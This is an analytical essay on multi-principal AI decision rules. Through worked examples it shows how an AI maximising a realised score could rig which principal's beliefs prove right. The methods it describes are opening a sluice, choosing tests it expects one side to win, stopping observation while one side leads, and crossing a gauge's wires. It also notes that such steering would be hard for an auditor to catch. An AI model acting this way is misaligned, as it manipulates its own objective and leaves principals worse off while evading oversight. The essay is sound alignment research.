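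The rescaling makes this mismatch easy to miss. Critch and Russell's formula multiplies each principal's expected utility by w_j × P_j and never rescales these products to sum to one. After a high reading, they are 0.45 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob. Rescaling them to 0.9 and 0.1 doesn't change which project the AI should fund, because it doubles both projects' scores. But to decide whether to open the sluice, the AI has to compare the value of a high reading with the value of a low one, and that comparison depends on the size of the products. Their sum, 0.5, is the probability of a high reading under M. Rescaling divides by that probability, and averaging over Q then multiplies by the probability of a high reading under Q, which is different.

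With the sluice open, the AI gives "high" a probability of 0.99 and M gives it 0.5. The realised score therefore counts what happens after a high reading at 1.98 times its value under the exact rule, and what happens after a low reading at 0.02 times. By opening the sluice, the AI changes these multipliers in favour of the reading that leads to the better outcome.

Dropping the rescaling alone would not correct the score. With weights of 0.45 and 0.05 after "high", and 0.05 and 0.45 after "low", leaving the river alone would score 0.5 × 4.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 2.7. Opening the sluice would score 0.99 × 4.5 + 0.01 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 3.96, so the AI would still open it.

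A developer could make this mistake without writing down Q. In reinforcement learning, a system tries behaviours, receives a numerical score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If developers trained an AI this way in a real environment, using the realised score, the training runs would contain the readings that actually occurred. Runs with the sluice open would nearly always show "high" and score about 8, while runs with it shut would average 5.4. Training would therefore favour opening the sluice, even if the AI had no explicit model of the river and no representation of the weights.

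Over many rounds, the AI's behaviour could also determine which principal looks right. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) models a single AI whose policy determines what data it receives, and whose beliefs settle on whichever of its available models best fits those data, even if all of them are wrong. With the sluice always open, the true figure is 99%. Alice's 90% and Bob's 10% are both wrong, but Alice's is much closer, so after enough readings she would have almost all the weight.

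### Correcting the score

The exact rule averages Alice's utility over her probabilities and Bob's over his. An AI that collects experience in the real world gets histories in different proportions, but a standard method converts one average into the other. According to mathematics notes from NYU, the method is to multiply each outcome by its probability under the desired distribution, divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. Statisticians call this fraction a *likelihood ratio*.

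Suppose that the score uses corrected weights of w_j × P_j(h) / Q(h), where h is the whole history of actions and observations, in place of the rescaled ones. The part of the expected score that comes from principal j is then

Σ_h Q(h) × w_j × [P_j(h) / Q(h)] × U_j(h) = w_j × Σ_h P_j(h) × U_j(h).

The right-hand side is principal j's starting weight times j's expected utility under j's own beliefs. Summing this over the principals gives the exact rule. The AI's probabilities of choosing its own actions appear in both P_j(h) and Q(h) and cancel, so only the forecasts of the observations matter.

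With the sluice open, the numbers are as follows.

| Reading | AI's forecast | Alice's corrected weight | Bob's corrected weight | Best project scores | Minus the loss of water | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.99 | 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.99 = 0.455 | 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.99 = 0.051 | 4.55 (Alice's) | 0.51 | 4.04 |
| Low | 0.01 | 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 5 | 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.01 = 45 | 90 (Bob's) | 50 | 40 |

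The AI expects 0.99 × 4.04 + 0.01 × 40 = 4.4, the same as under the exact rule. Leaving the river alone still scores 5.4, so the AI no longer gains by opening the sluice.

The corrected weights don't sum to one. After a high reading with the sluice open, they sum to about 0.5, because the AI made that reading almost certain and the score discounts it. A low reading would be very unlikely under the AI's forecast, so the score scales the weights up after one. By that forecast, Alice's corrected weight averages 0.99 × 0.455 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.5, the weight she started with. As QuantEcon's *Likelihood Ratio Processes* explains, a likelihood ratio always averages 1 under the distribution in its denominator, so the correction restores the martingale under the AI's own forecast. However, large weights on rare histories make the score hard to estimate from experience. According to *Low Variance Off-policy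 Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022), the variance under this kind of weighting can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

The correction works under two conditions. First, Q must give some probability to every history that any principal thinks possible. *Multiplicative Functionals*, an online chapter on likelihood ratios, describes the general restriction that reweighting cannot restore an event that had zero probability under the original distribution. Suppose opening the sluice made a high reading certain. Alice and Bob would still think a low one possible, but it would never occur, so no weight could make it count, and opening would score 4 instead of 4.4.

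Here the gap makes opening look worse than it should, but it can also make opening look better. If Alice and Bob each lost 3 from the open sluice, the exact rule would give opening a score of 2.4. The low reading would contribute −0.6 to that score, because the loss of water would outweigh the value of Bob's project. Leaving out the low reading would raise the score to 3. So an AI could improve its score by making it impossible to reach the histories in which its principals expect to do badly.

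The second condition concerns utilities that depend on things the AI never observes. Suppose Bob is sure his project will be worth 2 to him, the AI thinks it has an even chance of failing, and nobody will learn whether it failed before the AI is scored. If the score uses the utility Bob actually gets, the AI will estimate that utility at 1. After a low reading with the sluice shut, the corrected weights are 0.1 for Alice and 0.9 for Bob, so Alice's project scores 0.1 × 10 = 1 and Bob's scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The AI would therefore fund Alice's project whichever reading it gets, and Bob could not win the bet he had accepted.

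To match the exact rule, the score has to use Bob's own expectation of his utility, given everything the AI has observed. After a low reading, that values his project at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the AI funds it. But the AI then gets credit for what Bob believes it has achieved. If Bob is wrong about his project in a way that no observation will reveal, the score gives the AI no incentive to account for the error. The same is true of the exact rule, because Pareto optimality by the principals' own beliefs requires it.

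### What if Alice and Bob know about the sluice?

So far, Alice's and Bob's forecasts have stayed at 90% and 10% even with the sluice open. But the exact rule uses conditional forecasts, and if two people understood the sluice, each person's probability for "high" would depend on whether it was open.

Suppose both say that "high" is 99% likely once the sluice is open. A high reading is then no evidence about which of them predicts better, so their weights stay at 0.5 each. The AI would fund Alice's project, which scores 0.5 × 10 = 5, and losing the water would reduce this to 4. Leaving the river alone is still worth 5.4. Opening the sluice is therefore worth even less than before, because it removes a bet that both wanted.

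The table compares the two objectives under different assumptions about what the principals and the AI believe.

| "High" with the sluice open, by Alice's and Bob's forecasts | "High" with it shut, by the AI's forecast | Realised score: leave alone | Realised score: open | Exact rule: leave alone | Exact rule: open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 5.4 | 7.93 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| 90% and 10% | 10% | 2.52 | 7.93 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
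| 99% and 99% | 50% | 5.4 | 4 | 5.4 | 4 |
| 99% and 99% | 10% | 2.52 | 4 | 5.4 | 4 |
| 99% and 10% | 50% | 5.4 | 8.01 | 5.4 | 4.85 |

In the third row, good conditional forecasts are enough to keep the sluice shut even if the AI maximises its realised score, but in the fourth they are not. If the AI agrees with Bob about the undisturbed river, it expects a low reading to shift the weights to Bob, whose project is worth little, so it opens the sluice to spoil the test. Nobody wins the bet, the weights stay equal and Alice's project gets the money. The AI would do this whenever it thought "high" was less than about 31% likely with the sluice shut. Telling the principals what the AI can do therefore helps, but it doesn't make it safe for the AI to maximise its realised score.

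The last row is the hardest case for the exact rule. Alice knows that the sluice works, but Bob doesn't believe it. She believes that opening it would raise her chance of winning the bet from 90% to 99%, which is worth another 0.9 to her, or 0.45 after multiplying by her starting weight. A loss of 1 each outweighs that gain, but if each of them lost less than 0.45, the exact rule would have the AI open the sluice. Bob would expect to lose only the water, but the AI forecasts that he would also lose nearly all his chance of getting his project.

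So the exact rule still leaves a limited incentive to steer. The AI may act to win a bet for Alice if she thinks the action will work. This incentive is about an eighth as large as the one from the realised score in the same case, where the AI would accept a loss of 3.61 per principal. Unlike that one, it doesn't depend on the AI's own forecast, and Bob could remove it by learning how the sluice works. If he also said 99%, the AI would have no reason to accept any loss to open it. The exact rule can still favour observations on which the principals disagree, but it gives the AI no reason to act on its private knowledge of who will turn out to be right.

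### Actions nobody thought of

The theorem assumes that the principals have considered everything the AI can do, because Critch and Russell require each principal's model to contain the same sets of actions and possible observations. If Alice and Bob have never heard of the sluice, they have no probability for "high" given that it is open, so the exact rule cannot assign a value to opening it until somebody supplies that probability.

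A developer could carry over Alice and Bob's old forecasts, as in the original example, which makes opening the sluice worth 4.4, or use the AI's forecast for both of them, which makes it worth 4. Either way, the AI leaves the sluice shut. But these figures assume that Alice and Bob would recognise the loss of water. The exact rule uses what they expect to get, and people who don't know about the sluice may not know that it drains their reservoir. If the developer carries over both their old forecasts and their old expectations, opening the sluice is worth 5.4, the same as leaving the river alone, so the rule gives the AI no reason to prefer either. If Alice and Bob also mistakenly believed that opening the sluice would water their gardens, the rule would favour opening it.

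Unforeseen observations cause a different problem. Suppose the flood knocks over the gauge, which then shows an error message that both principals gave zero probability. All the terms in the formula are then zero, and Critch and Russell note that the policy from that point on "can be anything". The AI gains nothing by causing the error, because the principals' zero probabilities give it no weight in the plan. But if it happens anyway, the AI could give the money to Alice, give it to Bob or waste it, and its policy would still count as Pareto-optimal.

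It would be hard to avoid such gaps by asking people for all their forecasts in advance. With two possible actions and two possible readings at each step, ten steps produce more than a million histories, so the principals would have to supply general models of how the world works instead of a list of probabilities. One referee of the paper by Desai and colleagues thought this impractical because people may be unwilling or unable to express their beliefs precisely enough. Critch suggests that a machine should probably learn the principals' beliefs. That could fill the gaps, but the AI's performance would then depend on probabilities that a machine had attributed to people for situations they had never considered.

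### What the frozen lake tested

The frozen lake simulation by Desai and colleagues tests the exact rule. Principal 1 believed that moves never fail, while Principal 2 gave each move a 0.2 chance of failing. The researchers combined the two principals' models into a single decision problem with a hidden coin. They then computed a policy with point-based value iteration, a method that works out the best action for a sample of possible beliefs (331 in this case) and uses those results to approximate the rest.

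In the run where every move succeeded, the agent turned towards Principal 1's goal at frame 9, after eight successes. The weights behind this turn follow the martingale result. With equal weights, the hidden-coin probability of a successful move is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. A success raises Principal 1's weight to about 0.56 and a failure cuts it to zero, so its average stays at 0.9 × 0.56 = 0.5. If moves in fact never fail, Principal 1's weight rises slightly with each move.

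This also explains why Principal 2 stayed hopeful for so long. Principal 2 believed there was only a 17% chance that all eight moves would succeed, and any failure would have settled the matter permanently.

The experiment shows the weights shifting as the theorem requires, but it could not have revealed steering because the agent had no way to change how slippery the ice was. The agent also planned with the principals' own models, so it had no separate forecast to exploit. A test of steering would need an action, such as spreading grit on the ice, that would leave both principals slightly worse off and have an effect neither had foreseen. One could then compare an agent that plans by the exact rule with one that learns from its realised score. The sluice calculation implies that only the second should spread grit to shift the weights.

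The theorem allows hidden states, but the lake experiment also had none, because Desai and colleagues kept it simple by letting the agent always see which square it was on. One referee wanted an environment with hidden states, to match the rest of the paper, and another objected that the problem had very few states and that the principals' models left nothing about them hidden. Because the agent could see whether it had reached a goal, each principal's utility depended only on the observed history, so the second condition for the score correction held automatically. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about cases like Bob's project, where the principals and the AI disagree about something none of them can check.

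## Can an AI favour one principal by choosing what to observe?

An AI that maximises its realised score can favour Alice without interfering with the river or the gauge. It can run the tests it expects her to win, skip the ones it expects Bob to win, and stop measuring as soon as she is ahead. Every result it records would be genuine. The exact rule gives the AI no such reason to take sides, but an AI that follows it will use its principals' resources to investigate questions that neither of them cares about, provided that they disagree about the answers.

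### Paying to see the colour

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by making a free observation before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof. Someone who looks first can pick the best action for each possible result, while someone who doesn't look has to pick one action for all of them. Looking first cannot give a lower expected utility, because the person who looked could always ignore the result and do what the other would have done. It gives a higher one unless the same action is best whatever the result.

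The exact rule treats Alice and Bob as one imaginary decision-maker who is unsure how the hidden coin landed, so Good's theorem applies. Each number in the table is the amount that a division of the cake adds to the exact rule's total for that colour, with starting weights of 0.5. For example, giving Alice all of a red cake adds 0.5 × 0.9 × 30 = 13.5.

| What the AI does | If red | If green | Total |
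|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | 13.5 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Halves | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Whole cake to Bob | 1.5 | 13.5 | 15 |
| *Best choice for each colour* | *13.5* | *13.5* | *27* |

If the AI cannot see the cake, it does best by halving it, for a total of 20. If it looks first, it can reach 27. Suppose looking lowers Alice's and Bob's payoffs by the same amount. The AI would look as long as each of them lost less than 7. If looking didn't lower their payoffs, but the AI only had time either to look or to do a chore worth 5 to each of them, it would look.

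The gain arises because the best attainable total is a *convex* function of Alice's weight, which means that a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The total falls from 30 to 20 as her weight rises from 0 to 1/3, stays at 20 until her weight reaches 2/3, and climbs back to 30 at a weight of 1. Seeing the colour moves her weight from 0.5, where the total is 20, to either 0.9 or 0.1, where it is 27. The average weight is still 0.5, as the martingale result requires.

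A doctor who orders a blood test relies on the same theorem, but the result helps show which treatment will work, whereas the colour of the cake doesn't affect how much anybody will enjoy it. If Alice assigns probability p to red and Bob assigns the same probability to green, looking is worth 30p − 20 once p passes 2/3. That is nothing at 60%, 7 at 90% and 9.7 at 99%. Critch and Russell give the example of a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The year affects no other decision that either person will make, but whoever settles the bet has to look it up.

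Small disagreements add up. Suppose Alice says 60% and Bob says 40% on each of two unrelated trivia questions. One answer alone would move the weights only to 0.6 and 0.4, and the AI would still halve the cake. If both answers turn out as Alice expected, her weight rises to about 0.69 and she gets the whole cake. Looking up both answers lifts the total to 20.4. With enough such questions, the total approaches 30, because Alice and Bob each become almost certain of getting the entire cake.

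Alice and Bob cannot both be right. Whoever wins, the bet yields 30 between them instead of the 40 from sharing, and looking reduces that total further. If looking lowers each payoff by 6, both expect 27 − 6 = 21 and prefer that to sharing. But whatever the colour turns out to be, one of them ends up with 24 and the other with −6, for a total of 18. That is less than half of what they would have had if the AI had cut the cake without looking.

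Critch and Russell add that such contracts help only if the principals will still honour them after the bets in them are decided. An AI that keeps looking for new disagreements makes this less likely, because one principal is then more likely to lose too much to want to continue.

An AI can follow Good's theorem and still leave people worse off. A distinction in a 1931 forerunner of the theorem, by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, explains how. By Torsell's account, she gave two arguments about someone who places a long series of bets. The first assumes that the person's probabilities match how often things happen, and concludes that they would actually gain at least as much with more evidence. The second drops that assumption and concludes only that their *expected* gains would be at least as large. Only the second argument supports the exact rule, so the extra 7 that the rule yields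 in the cake example exists only in Alice's and Bob's expectations.

### Choosing a test for its winner

Under the realised score, the AI can use a prediction of who will win, which it did not need in the cake example.

In a variant of the sluice example, two tests, X and Y, replace the river gauge, and each favours either Alice or Bob. Alice thinks each test has a 90% chance of favouring her, while Bob thinks that chance is 10%. A result that favours Alice therefore moves the weights to 0.9 for her and 0.1 for Bob, and a result that favours Bob does the reverse. The AI forecasts a 90% chance that X will favour Alice and a 10% chance that Y will. If the AI is correct, Alice is right about X and Bob is right about Y, so neither is the better forecaster overall.

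The AI scores 9 after a win for Alice and 1.8 after a win for Bob, as it did with the gauge. It therefore expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 8.28 from running X and 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 2.52 from running Y. Without a test, the weights stay equal and the AI funds Alice's project for a score of 5. The table also covers running both tests, assuming their results are independent.

| Tests the AI runs | Expected realised score | Value under the exact rule |
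|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| X only | 8.28 | 5.4 |
| Y only | 2.52 | 5.4 |
| Both | 5.17 | 5.76 |

An AI that maximises its realised score runs X. It does not run Y, even if Y is the only test available, and it would accept a loss of up to 2.48 per principal to stop someone else from running Y. More generally, it is willing to run a free test of this kind only if the test gives Alice at least a 44% chance of winning.

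Turning down free information doesn't contradict Good's theorem here, because the theorem assumes that a decision-maker decides whether to observe using the same probabilities that the result will then update. The AI decides using its own forecast, while the weights change according to Alice's and Bob's forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues list "refusing to learn" among the pitfalls for agents that work out their goals as they go.

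Under the exact rule, the AI would run both tests if they were free. If it had time for only one, X and Y would tie at 5.4, because the calculation leaves out its private view of who will win. This gives Bob limited protection, since anything can break the tie, including the order in which the tests are listed, and the AI expects the choice of test to largely decide who gets the money.

Differences in confidence would also break the tie. In this example, a test's value under the exact rule is 5 times Alice's probability that she will win plus 1 times Bob's probability that he will. Suppose that Alice is 95% sure of winning one test and Bob is 90% sure of winning it, while for another test the figures are reversed. Because Alice's project is worth more, the AI would choose the first test, which she is surer of winning and which is worth 5.65 against 5.45. This helps her only if her confidence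 is justified. If she is overconfident, the AI has picked the bet on which she is more badly mistaken.

The harm from selective testing depends on what it is compared with. By the AI's forecast, running X gives Alice an expected 9 and Bob 0.2. If the AI funded Alice's project without a test, she would get 10 and Bob nothing, so X leaves Bob slightly better off. If a coin toss chose between X and Y, the expected benefits would be 5 for Alice and 1 for Bob. Someone who cares only about the total could therefore defend choosing X over a coin toss, since 9.2 is more than 6, but should prefer to skip the test, which yields 10. The AI runs X because a win for Alice gives her benefit a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.5. Bob accepted the deal expecting 1.8 from either test, but the AI runs the one it believes he will almost certainly lose.

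An auditor would have trouble catching this. The records would show one properly run test with a true result, and no missing water. To see anything wrong, the auditor would have to know that Y was available and what the AI expected from it. Even then, the AI might have had an ordinary reason for choosing X, such as its price.

The AI can do slightly better by waiting for the result of X before deciding whether to run Y. If Alice wins X, the AI should stop, because running Y would cut its expected score from 9 to about 5.5. If Bob wins X, the AI should run Y, which raises its expected score from 1.8 to about 2.3. This plan has an overall expected score of 8.33, compared with 8.28 for running X alone.

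### Stopping while Alice is ahead

An AI can favour one principal by choosing when to stop observing, even if it has no idea who will win. Suppose it can take repeated readings from the river gauge, and each is independent and equally likely to be "high" or "low". Alice still gives "high" 90% every time and Bob gives it 10%, so they are equally wrong. Each high reading multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by nine, and each low reading divides it by nine, so only the difference between the number of highs and lows matters. When there has been one more high than low, Alice's weight is 0.9.

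The AI stops the first time high readings outnumber low ones. It succeeds on the first reading half the time. If that reading is low, it needs two highs in a row to succeed by the third, and the sequence low, high, high has a probability of 1/8. Its chance of success within three readings is therefore 5/8. If Alice and Bob had fixed the number of readings at three in advance, Alice would have finished ahead only half the time. With no limit on the number of readings, the AI is certain to succeed, because heads will at some point outnumber tails if a fair coin is flipped enough times.

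| Readings allowed | Real chance that Alice gets ahead | Chance by Bob's beliefs | Chance by Alice's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 10.9% | 98.1% |
| 9 | 75.4% | 11.1% | 99.97% |
| 99 | 92.0% | 11.1% | Almost 100% |
| No limit | 100% | 1/9, or 11.1% | 100% |

With up to three free readings, this rule gives the AI an expected realised score of 6.32, against 5.55 if it had to take all three. With unlimited free readings it would score 9, and it could do better by waiting for a lead of two, which would raise Alice's weight to 0.988. A lead of one is certain to come eventually, but the average number of readings before it does is infinite, so any fixed penalty per reading would lead the AI to give up after a bad enough run.

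An AI that chooses when to stop only needs to be free to decide, after each reading, whether to take another. It doesn't need influence over the river, as it would to open the sluice, or knowledge that the principals lack, as it would to choose between X and Y.

Under the exact rule, the AI cannot raise Alice's average weight in this way. Under the hidden-coin probabilities, its chance of ever getting her ahead is 5/9, the average of Alice's probability of 1 and Bob's of 1/9. Her weight is 0.9 if the AI succeeds and dwindles to zero if it never does, so her average weight is 5/9 × 0.9 = 0.5, which is what she started with.

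### What Ville's inequality promises Bob

By Bob's beliefs, the AI has at most a 1/9 chance of getting Alice ahead by one, however many readings it takes. Any sequence of readings that ends the first time Alice leads by one contains one more high than low. The other highs and lows pair off, and Alice and Bob give each pair the same probability, so the extra high makes the whole sequence exactly nine times as likely by Alice's beliefs as by Bob's. The total probability of all such sequences is therefore also nine times as large by Alice's beliefs. Alice's total cannot exceed 1, so Bob's cannot exceed 1/9.

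The French mathematician Jean Ville published the general result in 1939. *Ville's inequality* applies to any quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative, and at each step has an expected next value no higher than its present one. The chance that such a quantity ever reaches a level b is at most 1/b. Under Bob's beliefs, the ratio of Alice's weight to his meets these conditions. He gives it a 10% chance of growing ninefold and a 90% chance of shrinking to a ninth, so its expected next value equals its present one (0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1). *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives a related theorem that the expected value of such a quantity is at most 1 under any rule for when to stop. So under Bob's beliefs, a cleverer stopping rule would not help the AI get round the limit.

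The real chance of reaching the level is often below Ville's limit. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) identifies three possible sources of the gap. The quantity may overshoot the level, it may tend to decline on the way there, or some of it may remain in runs that never reach the level. In one of the paper's examples, an observer tests whether a coin is fair or lands heads 90% of the time, and stops when the evidence against fairness reaches 20 to 1. Ville's limit is 5%, but a fair coin produces that much evidence within 50 tosses only 3.5% of the time, and the difference is almost entirely due to overshoot.

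In the river example with no limit on readings, all three sources are zero by Bob's beliefs. The ratio moves by factors of nine, so when Alice gets ahead it lands exactly on 9. Its expected value doesn't fall between readings, and it shrinks towards zero on runs where Alice never gets ahead. Bob therefore puts the chance of Alice getting ahead at exactly 1/9. With a limit of three readings, the chance falls slightly, to 10.9%, because some runs end before the AI can catch up.

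The guarantee fails in reality because the readings don't follow Bob's forecast. When "high" really has a 50% chance, the ratio's expected value after one reading is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1/9, or about 4.56 times its previous value. de la Peña and colleagues also derive a limit for quantities that tend to rise. They add the starting value and the expected increases up to the stopping point, then divide by b. For the river, this raises the limit on Alice's chance from 0.11 to 0.51 for one reading and 0.63 for up to three, just above the real chances of 0.5 and 0.625.

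A plan can be certain to work and yet have only one chance in nine by Bob's beliefs, because those beliefs are wrong about the river. Bob is sure that, in the long run, about nine readings in ten will be low, so he gives zero probability to an endless series in which half are high, which is what the river produces. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) recounts Ville's proof that a forecast gives an event zero probability exactly when some strategy of betting against the forecast would make the bettor infinitely rich if the event happened. A guarantee that rests on Bob's forecast gives him no real protection, because the forecast rules out what actually happens.

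Statisticians value the inequality because it lets them keep collecting data without fixing a stopping point in advance. Shafer's *Testing by betting* proposes testing a forecast by betting against it at the odds it implies. The factor by which the bettor multiplies the money at risk measures the evidence against the forecast. Shafer suggests that a factor of 5 might deserve attention and 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. An earlier version, *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), explains that this factor is a likelihood ratio. It also argues that bettors can decide as they go what to bet on next and whether to continue without "sampling to a foregone conclusion", because a large gain remains unlikely if the forecast is right.

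On this view, Alice's forecasts are a strategy for betting against Bob, and the ratio of her weight to his is her winnings. When the AI stops with her ninefold ahead, she has real evidence against Bob's forecast, which is wrong, but this doesn't show that hers is right. Shafer similarly notes that when a bettor loses money, the loss may favour the forecast over the bettor's alternative, but a third forecast may be better than both. Here the third forecast is 50%. Someone using Bob's forecasts to bet against Alice, with the same freedom to stop, would also have been certain to gain ninefold. By deciding when to stop, the AI decides which person's error is exposed, and the other person gains weight.

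The more accurate Bob's forecasts are, the better protected he is against this. If the true chance of "high" is p, and p is below one half, the AI's chance of ever getting Alice ahead is p/(1 − p). That is 2/3 when p is 40%, 1/4 when p is 20%, and 1/9 when p is 10%, exactly as Bob forecasts. A stopping rule doesn't change the river, whereas a sluice would let the AI overturn even a correct forecast. But if the AI knows Bob is right, it can decline to take any readings. His weight then stays at 0.5, and the AI funds Alice's project.

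## Is this a way of manipulating the AI's own objective?

That depends on what counts as the objective. An AI that steers whose beliefs prove right does not change the formula for its score, but it changes how much each principal's goals count in that score, and therefore which goals it pursues. The same can happen to any agent that is still learning its goals while acting on them. Armstrong and colleagues developed a general theory of such agents, and the realised score fits it exactly.

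In their framework, an agent acts and observes for a fixed number of steps, which produces a complete history h. A *reward function* R assigns a number to every complete history, much as a principal's utility function does. The agent doesn't know at the start which reward function is the right one. A *learning process* specifies how probable each one is after each history, written P(R | h). The value of a policy is then

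V = Σ_h P(h | policy) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R(h).

The agent predicts which histories the policy will lead to, values each history using the goals it will have learned by then, and averages the results. Its actions affect the history, so they can also affect which goals it learns.

### Which parent to ask

In the example of the child who chooses a career by asking one parent, the child adopts whichever goal that parent names. A child with the banker's goal values succeeding as a banker at 10, and a child with the doctor's goal values succeeding as a doctor at 1. Armstrong and colleagues keep the rule for adopting a goal fixed and vary what the child expects the parents to say.

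| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

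In the last row, the child can get 10 by asking the mother or 1 by asking the father, so the child asks the mother. In the other rows, the choice of parent doesn't change the average result of the learning, which makes the process *unriggable*.

To be *uninfluenceable*, a process must meet a stricter condition, which is that a fixed rule specifies how likely each goal is to be right in each environment the agent might be in. Learning a goal then means learning about the environment and applying the rule. When the parents are sure to agree, the environment already determines which career is right, and either parent will reveal it.

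The middle row fails this test. In one possible case, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is right. Her answer doesn't rule out this case, so banking must be right in it. But a child who asks the father becomes certain that medicine is right, so by the same reasoning medicine must be right in this case, and no fixed rule can satisfy both requirements.

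Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has the same expected results as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. But the equivalent process may involve strange goals. In their version of the middle row, if both parents would say "banker", the right goal is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's.

### Shifting weights as a learning process

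The framework applies to Alice and Bob if their utilities replace the reward functions, the shifting weights replace P(R | h), and the AI's own forecast replaces P(h | policy). V is then the realised score. V is instead the exact rule if the hidden-coin probabilities replace the AI's own forecast and each utility depends only on what the AI observes.

The weights are uninfluenceable under the hidden-coin probabilities. In Critch and Russell's combined decision problem, the coin picks Alice's environment or Bob's before the AI acts, and no action can change that pick. The fixed rule is to pursue Alice's goals in Alice's environment and Bob's goals in Bob's.

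Under the AI's own forecast, the same weights are riggable, because opening the sluice raises Alice's average weight from 0.5 to 0.892. But suppose the AI thought "high" was 50% likely whether or not it opened the sluice. Alice's weight would then average 0.5 either way, so the weights would be unriggable. The two cases differ only in the AI's beliefs about the sluice, since the formula for the weights and Alice's and Bob's forecasts are the same in both.

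A developer therefore needs to check more than the update rule to tell whether the weights are riggable. Weights that are unriggable when the AI starts work may become riggable just because the AI learns how its actions affect the gauge.

### Making everyone worse off

An agent with a riggable process may choose a plan that is worse by every goal it might learn. Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* if some other policy is guaranteed to do better by all of those goals. They illustrate this by adding a penalty of 1 for asking the mother. Suppose the child knows that she will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Asking the mother yields 9 by the banker's standard and 0 by the doctor's, while asking the father yields 10 and 1. The child still asks the mother, because the value formula scores each choice by the goal the child would learn from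 it, which gives 9 for asking the mother and 1 for asking the father.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent maximising V never makes such a sacrifice if its learning process is unriggable. If the process is riggable, some set of substitute reward functions would lead the agent to make one. The substitution has to preserve mixtures, so that a half-and-half mix of two original reward functions becomes a half-and-half mix of their replacements. The theorem doesn't imply that every riggable process leads to a sacrifice with its original reward functions, but the one in the sluice example does.

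| Plan | Alice gets | Bob gets | Alice's average final weight | Realised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the river alone and fund Alice's project | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Open the sluice and fund Alice's project | 9 | −1 | 0.892 | 7.92 |

The first plan is better for both people, but the second scores higher because the extra 0.392 of weight on Alice adds 3.92, while the lost water subtracts only 1.

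The AI can do very slightly better still by opening the sluice and funding Bob's project in the 1% of cases where the gauge shows "low". Bob then ends up with 1 instead of 0, so the sacrifice is not strictly certain. It would be certain if the sluice always produced a high reading, or if Bob's project were worth only 1, since the AI would then fund Alice's project after either reading.

The proof for unriggable processes sets a threshold for each person between the results of the two plans, such as 9.5 for Alice and −0.5 for Bob. The first plan always scores above both thresholds, and the second always scores below them. If Alice's weight averaged 0.5 under both plans, the weighted average of the thresholds would be 4.5 for both, so the first plan would have to score more than 4.5 and the second less. This argument fails with steering because steering changes the average weight. With the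 sluice open, the thresholds average about 8.42, so the second plan can score below that and still score more than the first.

### When the average weight stays the same

Keeping the average fixed does not prevent all manipulation. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as White or Black, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals without swapping the sides, so that it plays White with the goal that Black should win, or the reverse. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals and then loses.

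Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, had already found this gap. He imagined an agent that was evenly unsure whether it was right to bake cakes or to kill people, and that could make one cake or cause three deaths. If the agent doesn't ask which is right, each death counts as half, so causing three scores 1.5. If it has worked out that the answer would be "cake", asking would lead it to bake one cake and score 1, so it kills three people without asking. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would want to ask.

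Armstrong's first remedy was a condition he called "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may change the average probability that a given goal is right. He then showed that this was not enough. Suppose the agent can produce three of the easy option but only one of the hard option, and doesn't yet know which is which. A reliable informant would tell it that the hard option is the right one. Hearing this would cut its expected score from 1.5 to 1, so it avoids the informant. Doing so doesn't violate the condition, because cake and death are each 50% likely to be right whether the agent listens or not.

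Armstrong therefore strengthened the condition so that the average must also stay the same given any particular fact, such as "cake is the easy option". The swap in the chess example violates this condition because, if the coin lands heads, it changes the agent's goal from a win for White to a win for Black. He admitted that it was unclear how to build an agent that satisfied the condition, and that the condition might be too strict to be useful.

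The same gap can appear with shifting weights. Suppose we change the sluice example so that a high river cuts the value of Alice's project to 2 but leaves Bob's worth 10, while a low river does the reverse. The AI still thinks the two are equally likely. With an honest gauge, the person who predicted correctly gets a weight of 0.9, but that person's project is worth only 2, so the AI scores 1.8.

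Now suppose the AI can cross the gauge's wires, so that the gauge shows "high" when the river is low and "low" when it is high, and neither Alice nor Bob takes this into account. The weight goes to the person whose project is worth 10, and the score rises to 9. Even if crossing the wires left Alice and Bob each 5 worse off, the AI would score 4 and would still do it. The AI itself would forecast that each of them would then get 0 on average, compared with 1 if it left the gauge alone.

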